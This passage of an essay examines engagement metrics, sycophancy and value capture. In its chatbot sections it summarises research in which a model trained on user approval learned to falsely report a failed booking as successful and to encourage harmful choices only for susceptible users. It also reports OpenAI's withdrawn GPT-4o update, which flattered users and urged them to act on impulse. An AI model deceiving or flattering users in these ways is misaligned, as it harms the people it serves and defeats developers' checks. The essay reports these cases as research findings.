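The prices people put on Facebook give this defence some support. In the 2018 experiment, the median user wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks, and the average was $180. Across the 172 million American users at the time, that average comes to $31 billion. After four weeks without Facebook, people asked up to 14% less to stay away for another four, which suggests they had partly overvalued it, but they still wanted a lot of money. Yet about 80% of them agreed that leaving had been good for them. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the prices or the survey answers are the better measure of welfare.

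People may also want a lot of money to leave a service because they fear being the only one to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. Their use of TikTok shows that they prefer it to being left out, though most people would take the usage figures as a sign that students are glad TikTok exists.

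Besides clicks and minutes, many companies track whether users come back weeks later, which can be a better proxy. In the model of the two selves, suppose that on a busy day the alternative to the app is worth 1.1 instead of 1. A user with p = 0 would still gain 4 from a session and opens the app, while a user with p = 0.8 would lose 0.4 and stays away. Over many days, the user who benefits less returns less often, even though their sessions are longer.

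In 2022, Facebook's analysts described a case of this kind, in which they sent users only the most important notifications. Use fell at first, but over about a year it rose above its earlier level. If they had tested the change for only two weeks, they would have rejected it. Retention is still an imperfect measure, because people also come back out of habit, as the *Digital Addiction* experiment showed.

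Another remedy is to ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten that person most wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's feed, and made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed avoided most of this problem.

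This is modest evidence for surveys, because half of the tweets available for the new feed came from the engagement ranking, and nobody used the feed in daily life. According to Milli and colleagues, the assumption that people are better off with what they say they want is largely untested. Most users also never answer surveys, so a company has to predict their answers and optimise those predictions.

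### Training a chatbot on approval

A chatbot writes its own content, so it can fit each answer to the person reading it. Scores from reward models based on paid raters' judgements already diverge from what people want when they are strongly optimised. Ratings from users are free and plentiful, but users are rating answers about their own lives, often before they know how the advice turned out.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more answers like those the simulated users had liked and fewer like those they had disliked.

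Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so.

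The chatbot learned to give harmful answers only to susceptible users, even when they made up just 2% of all users. Suppose half of all users approve of a sensible answer, while a harmful answer wins approval from 90% of susceptible users but only 10% of the others. Giving everyone the harmful answer would cut approval from 50% to 11.6%, but giving it only to susceptible users would raise approval to 50.8%. Training therefore favours a chatbot that can recognise these users, and in the experiment their background descriptions contained clues. A developer who checked average approval would see a slight improvement, and one who read a random sample of conversations would find almost nothing wrong.

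The usual remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues decided which answers the simulated users would like, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. The researchers concede that the feedback was unrealistic in one of their four settings, where users ask whether to try something harmful.

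### The update that OpenAI withdrew

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, showed a related failure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

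The update added a reward for thumbs-up ratings and a penalty for thumbs-down ones. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI could not say how much each change contributed.

Several checks failed to stop the release. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured flattery. Users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision, and has said it will now block a release over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

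The problem extended beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's members had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

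In an experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own life with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves as more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. They also rated its answers as 9% better and were more willing to use it again. A company that optimised either of those ratings would have chosen the chatbot that made people less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not follow up on whether anyone apologised.

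*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) extends this to repeated use. Its five studies, with 3,075 people in total, examined how advice from a flattering chatbot affects people's relationships. One of them followed participants over time. The paper reports that people came to find conversations with others harder work and less rewarding.

Some developers have optimised engagement directly. Irvine and colleagues (2023) trained companion chatbots to give answers that would keep users talking, and reported that conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. They did not measure whether users were better off.

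### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

People who feel lonely may turn to chatbots, so a correlation between chatbot use and loneliness is hard to interpret. In a four-week trial, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that the heaviest users ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused any of this.

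*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others. This evidence is similarly limited, because only 37% answered the second survey and the researchers did not assign participants to use or avoid the service.

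Randomised trials of companion chatbots have mostly found little effect, good or bad. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships. But De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely over shorter periods.

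*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) suggests how both results could be true. The researchers adjusted a model to seek a relationship with the user or to avoid one, and had people talk to it for a month. The relationship-seeking version put people in a better mood at the time, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this advantage shrank from session to session. After a month, there was no discernible difference between the two versions' effects on emotional or social health, but a developer who judged them by mood straight after a conversation would have preferred the relationship-seeking one.

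The newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concerns ordinary use. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users, 84% of whom used it mostly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. The amount they worked, their emotional state and their general wellbeing did not change significantly.

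Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. User ratings don't measure this human contact. Someone who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT may accurately rate it with a thumbs-up, but the rating won't reflect that they no longer needed to call their mother.

The result is less secure than the difference in loneliness suggests. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Zhao and colleagues found similar effects when they adjusted for dropout. Almost a fifth of those who finished the two-week version had broken the rules. The difference in loneliness was still there in a survey two weeks after the experiment, but only about 440 people answered it. The trial also compares using AI assistants with not using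 them, so, like the Facebook studies, it can't show how much of the effect comes from training on approval.

Dependence is difficult to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults' own sense of whether they depended on AI with their answers to researchers' dependence questionnaires and with the time they spent using AI. Neither measure closely matched their own sense. A developer who capped hours of use to prevent dependence would be relying on another poor proxy.

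Severe cases are probably rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people, but a trial with 625 participants would include only about one such person.

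## Living by a number: metrics, values and wellbeing

Companies choose engagement as a proxy for what their users want, but people also adopt proxies for themselves. Someone who starts counting steps to get healthier may end up caring mainly about the count. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a European holiday that a relative took with two old friends. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily total. Their Fitbits gave them a clear score for walking, but they had none for art or friendship, and Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more.

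### How a metric takes over

In what Nguyen calls value capture, a person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or a device then gives them a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The person lets this version dominate their decisions in that part of life, without adapting it to themselves.

People can use a proxy without being captured by it. Someone might aim for 8,000 steps a day, ask after a few months whether they feel better, and drop the target if they don't. Someone captured by the target would keep going even when their knees hurt. The change can be hard to see from outside. A survey of values would not detect it in the academics Nguyen describes, who would still say that they care about truth but who judge each article by its citations and then write more articles like the ones that did well.

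Nguyen's best evidence that capture is common comes from American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools. Applicants had once compared the schools' different missions and asked themselves what they wanted from a legal career. Later, most seemed to assume that the best school was the one with the highest rank. Nguyen acknowledges that some were being prudent, because employers look at the rankings too. That makes it hard to tell how many had changed their values.

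### Why a clear number attracts

People tend to believe what they can process easily, and a number is easy to process. It is also easy to defend to other people, because anyone can understand 12,000 steps, while few people can explain to a stranger why a particular walk moved them. Using a number also lets people avoid weighing unlike things, such as exercise against an evening with friends.

Games offer the same relief, and in his book *The Score* (2026) Nguyen asks why scores are delightful in games but deadening at work. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, his answer is that players control the score and can stop pursuing it whenever they like, whereas an employee who ignores a performance target may be fired. A score can also lead people to something richer than itself. Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026) quotes Nguyen: "Catching fish is the goal—but not the purpose—of fly-fishing."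 He gets bored beside a river within a minute, but when he is trying to catch trout he can concentrate for hours, and he begins to notice insects, birds and plants.

### Why consent does not settle the matter

Many people buy a step counter to motivate themselves. Nguyen thinks they can still be harmed, because the harm depends on how well the value fits them, whether or not they chose it freely.

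Nguyen borrows an idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, that people find out what to care about by trying a goal and noticing how their lives go while they pursue it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder grades and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and tried to move gracefully, and came home restored. A person who adopts an institution's metric gives up this kind of adjustment, because they have to accept the metric whole or not at all, like a software licence. They cannot change how a Fitbit counts, for example.

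Nguyen thinks a better metric would not help much, because large institutions need figures that strangers can collect in the same way everywhere and add up. The English once measured land in hides, where a hide was enough land to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only local people could judge it. A distant official can administer acres, but acreage doesn't show whether the land can support a family. Nguyen accepts this loss of information for joint efforts such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population, but sees little reason to accept it for fitness or music.

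The argument shows that a ready-made value fits less well than a carefully tailored one, but not that it fits less well than the values people arrive at unaided. Nguyen himself avoided most exercise for two decades because he thought of it as burning calories on a treadmill, and a step counter might have helped him.

### When the metric tracks the goal

Neth treats value capture as a case of proxy failure. Every simplified metric distorts values somewhat, so distortion alone does not make anyone worse off. On this reading, John and Shelley were worse off because they lost some operas and dinners. They would have lost nothing if their step counts had risen exactly when their lives were going better.

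Step counts track health up to a point. Paluch and colleagues (2022) combined 15 studies covering 47,471 adults and found that people who walked more were less likely to die during the study period. The benefit levelled off at about 6,000 to 8,000 steps a day for people over 60 and 8,000 to 10,000 for younger adults. Illness also makes people walk less, so walking does not explain the whole difference in death rates. The popular target of 10,000 steps comes from the name of a 1960s Japanese pedometer.

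Suppose someone's step count matches their health perfectly. Nguyen's main argument gives him little reason to object, because he defends tailoring values as a means to a better life, and this person already has the life that tailoring would bring. But they are not protected against change. If they injure a knee, caring only about steps gives them no reason to rest, whereas caring about health would. This is a real drawback of capture, but it is a risk that the proxy will fail later, and Neth could accept it.

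The two accounts differ more over people whose values have changed. Neth's model compares the proxy with a fixed standard. A person captured by a metric may sincerely judge their life by it, and judged that way, nothing has failed. A student who follows law school rankings before working out what they want from the law never had another standard. To say that such people are worse off, Nguyen needs evidence that doesn't depend on their present values, and he points to boredom, listlessness and dread.

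That works for the unhappy climber but not for someone who lives for money and loves it, and Nguyen concedes that captured people can be energetic and wholehearted. He could reply that shaping one's own values is good in itself, but he is undecided about that argument and dropped an earlier version of it. His complaint therefore holds for people whose new values make them miserable or leave them vulnerable to change, but for contented people it rests on a claim about autonomy that he has not yet defended.

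### What counting does to enjoyment

Experiments can test a simpler claim, that counting an activity makes it less enjoyable. Etkin (2016), in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, randomly assigned people to colour, walk or read with or without a running count, then asked them to rate their enjoyment from 1 to 7. Nobody's pay depended on their results. The effect sizes in the last column are calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

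| Activity | People in the experiment | Enjoyment without a count | Enjoyment with a count | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 105 | 5.13 | 4.63 | −0.37 |
| Walking, with a pedometer by choice | 91 | 5.33 | 4.82 | −0.47 |
| Walking, asked to check the pedometer | 100 | 5.21 | 4.47 | −0.78 |
| Reading | 310 | 5.97 | 5.19 | −0.55 |
| Reading, described as useful | the same 310 | 5.18 | 5.57 | +0.26 (not significant) |
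| Reading, recruited online | 236 | 5.64 | 5.27 | −0.24 |
| Reading, count shown on request | 66 | 5.37 | 4.68 | −0.59 |

People usually did more when they could see a count. For example, they coloured 26% more shapes, but they used fewer colours and judges found the results less creative. Walkers who checked their pedometers also felt 0.55 standard deviations less happy and satisfied at the end of the day. Online readers who lost their page count read 11% less in the next two minutes than readers who had never had one.

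Etkin argues that counting makes a pleasure feel like work. In support of this, counting did not reduce enjoyment among the readers who had been told that reading was useful. People do not expect this effect. In a separate survey, 88% wanted their steps counted, and on average they expected to enjoy walking more as a result.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. In the colouring and online experiments, the drop in enjoyment narrowly missed statistical significance. In the last experiment, 27.3% of readers with a count chose to go on reading, compared with 48.5% of the others. Etkin reports this difference as significant (p = 0.041), but the percentages correspond to 9 and 16 people in groups of 33, for which a standard chi-squared test gives about 0.08. In the pedometer experiment, the typical total, converted back from logarithms, was about 2,900 steps for walkers who chose a pedometer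 and 1,100 for those with a sealed one. That is very little for a student's day, so some people may not have worn the sealed devices properly.

Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that Etkin had to pay the participants, and that most of the tasks lasted ten minutes or less. Both are good reasons not to generalise to years of running or cycling, but their own evidence is much weaker. They surveyed 34 keen cyclists at a training camp in Mallorca and a triathlon club's awards dinner. Nearly all used a bike computer, and on average they said it made cycling more enjoyable. The survey would have missed anyone whom the numbers had put off cycling.

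A broader review, *Self‐quantification and consumer well‐being* (Jain, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024), combined 88 studies with 42,102 participants and found a positive overall relationship between self-tracking and wellbeing, partly offset by worse body image and lower self-esteem. But many people in such studies chose to track themselves. *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024) found in studies with 8,101 people that they prefer to quantify behaviour they consider important and within their control. A number that a person cannot improve may have a different effect. In *Older adults’ experiences of using a wearable activity tracker*, one woman in declining health found the record of her decreasing activity depressing.

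### Pursuing happiness and money

Some people monitor happiness itself. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) played Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* to volunteers, and those told to make themselves as happy as possible ended up less happy than those who just listened. Mauss and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 69 women to read either an article praising happiness or a similar one that did not mention it. Those who read about happiness then enjoyed a cheerful film less, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. The two groups reacted similarly to a sad film.

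These studies were small, and a later one had a different result. Ferguson and Sheldon (2013) found that people who tried to feel happier while listening to cheerful music felt happier than people who only listened. *The Rite of Spring*, used in one of the earlier studies, is poorly suited to cheering people up, so trying to feel happier may help when the means are suitable.

Survey results are also mixed. Ford and colleagues (2015) found that people more motivated to pursue happiness had lower wellbeing in the United States, about the same in Germany, and higher wellbeing in Russia and East Asia. Zerwas and colleagues (2024) separated wanting to be happy from worrying about whether one is happy enough. Among more than 1,800 Americans, only the worry was associated with lower wellbeing. Checking whether one is happy enough seems to do more harm than wanting to be happy, though unhappy people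 also have more reason to check.

There is more evidence on materialism, but it is mostly correlational. Dittmar and colleagues (2014) combined 259 samples and found a correlation of −0.19 between materialistic values and wellbeing, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in wellbeing between people. When materialism was measured only by how important people considered money, the correlation was about −0.1. Unhappy people may turn to possessions for comfort, so these correlations do not establish which comes first.

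Moldes and Ku (2020) combined experiments that exposed people to materialistic cues, and report that the cues lowered wellbeing. But brief cues are an unreliable method. Lodder and colleagues (2019) reviewed 246 experiments on reminders of money and found clear signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished. Kasser and colleagues (2014) tested a more substantial intervention, a short course for teenagers on spending, saving and sharing. Among those who started out highly materialistic, self-esteem rose over the following months compared with a control group. The trial was small, and self-esteem is only one part of wellbeing.

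### What income, GDP and life satisfaction leave out

Governments need some measure of how people are doing, and income is the easiest to collect. Income does matter to wellbeing. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) compared Swedish lottery players who had won different amounts and found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found that Americans' happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, except among the unhappiest 15–20%, for whom it levels off at about $100,000 a year.

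Under a logarithmic rule, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. An extra $10,000 adds about seven times as much for someone who earns $10,000 as for someone who earns $100,000. A government that maximised average income would count the two gains as equal. It would also abolish paid holidays if people earned more by working through them, because income doesn't measure time, health or safety.

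Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces in a year. If two parents stop looking after their own children and each pays the other $20,000 to do it instead, GDP rises by $40,000 but the children get no more care. A country that fells its forests adds the timber to GDP and subtracts nothing for the lost trees. A government that maximised GDP would therefore favour paid work over unpaid care and present output over future supplies, regardless of who received the proceeds.

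GDP is nevertheless a good rough guide to welfare. Jones and Klenow (2016) built a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality, and its correlation with GDP per person across countries was 0.98. The two measures could still differ widely for individual countries. French income per person was about two thirds of the American level, but French welfare was about 90% of the American level, mainly because the French lived longer, worked less and were more equal. Politicians can also inflate GDP figures. Martínez (2022) compared official growth rates with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%.

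Life satisfaction seems closer to the goal, because people judge their own lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction scores can also help predict behaviour. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found that people who gave low scores to a job, a partner or a neighbourhood were more likely to leave later. But small changes to a survey can shift the scores a lot. Deaton (2012) found that asking Americans about politics first lowered their life satisfaction scores by much more than the financial crisis had.

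Averages also assume that the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in a second town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9. The second town has the higher average, 6.5. But if the steps above 6 are half as large as those below, a 9 is worth 7.5, and the second town's average falls to 5.75, below the first town's 6. Bond and Lang (2019) argue that many published comparisons of happiness are open to this objection.

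A government that maximised average life satisfaction could lower people's expectations, move political questions to the end of the survey, or neglect future generations, who do not answer surveys. It could also get rid of unhappy people. In the early 1990s about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled Bhutan or were driven out by its government, which had already adopted "gross national happiness" as an aim. The motive was ethnic politics, and Bhutan had no national happiness survey yet, but its later surveys could not include the people who had gone.

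A proxy can visibly fail even when its goal is vague. GDP, for example, rises when parents pay each other to swap childcare, even though no more childcare is done. Fernández-Dols (2024) concludes otherwise in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, arguing that because abstract goals are vague, their proxies neither succeed nor fail, and society maintains an illusion of having reached the goals.

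### What counting is good for

Without metrics, people rely on impressions, which can be biased. A large school district in Florida used to ask teachers and parents to suggest children for its gifted programme. It then gave every seven- or eight-year-old a short screening test. Card and Giuliano (2016) found that the share of disadvantaged pupils placed in the programme rose by 180%, although the standard for entry stayed the same. The test measured only part of a child's ability, but it identified children whom teachers and parents had overlooked.

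Nguyen also says that early police statistics in New York exposed corruption and bias, but that officers then learned to improve their figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes. He admitted to 99% Invisible that he learned this from *The Wire*, a television drama. A survey by Eterno and Silverman (2010) provides better evidence for the second claim. More than a hundred retired senior officers said that pressure to cut crime had led to manipulated reports.

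Counting also helps people reach their goals. Harkin and colleagues (2016) combined 138 experiments, with 19,951 participants, that encouraged some people to monitor their progress towards a goal such as losing weight or quitting smoking. Those people did better than the others by 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. The effect was larger when they wrote their results down or made them public. Recording and publicising results are close to the features that Nguyen blames for capture, so the most effective kind of monitoring may also carry the greatest risk of it.

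People tended to improve what they monitored. Harkin advised recording meals to change a diet, but weight to lose weight. Step counters follow the same pattern. Ferguson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 39 earlier reviews and found that activity trackers added about 1,800 steps a day and reduced weight by about 1 kilogram, while effects on quality of life were typically small and often not significant.

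People who use a tracker can even lose less weight than people who keep a simpler record. Jakicic and colleagues (2016) put 471 overweight young adults through a weight-loss programme. After six months, half began logging their food and exercise on a website, and the other half received a wearable tracker. At the end of two years, the tracker group had lost an average of 3.5 kilograms and the website group 5.9.
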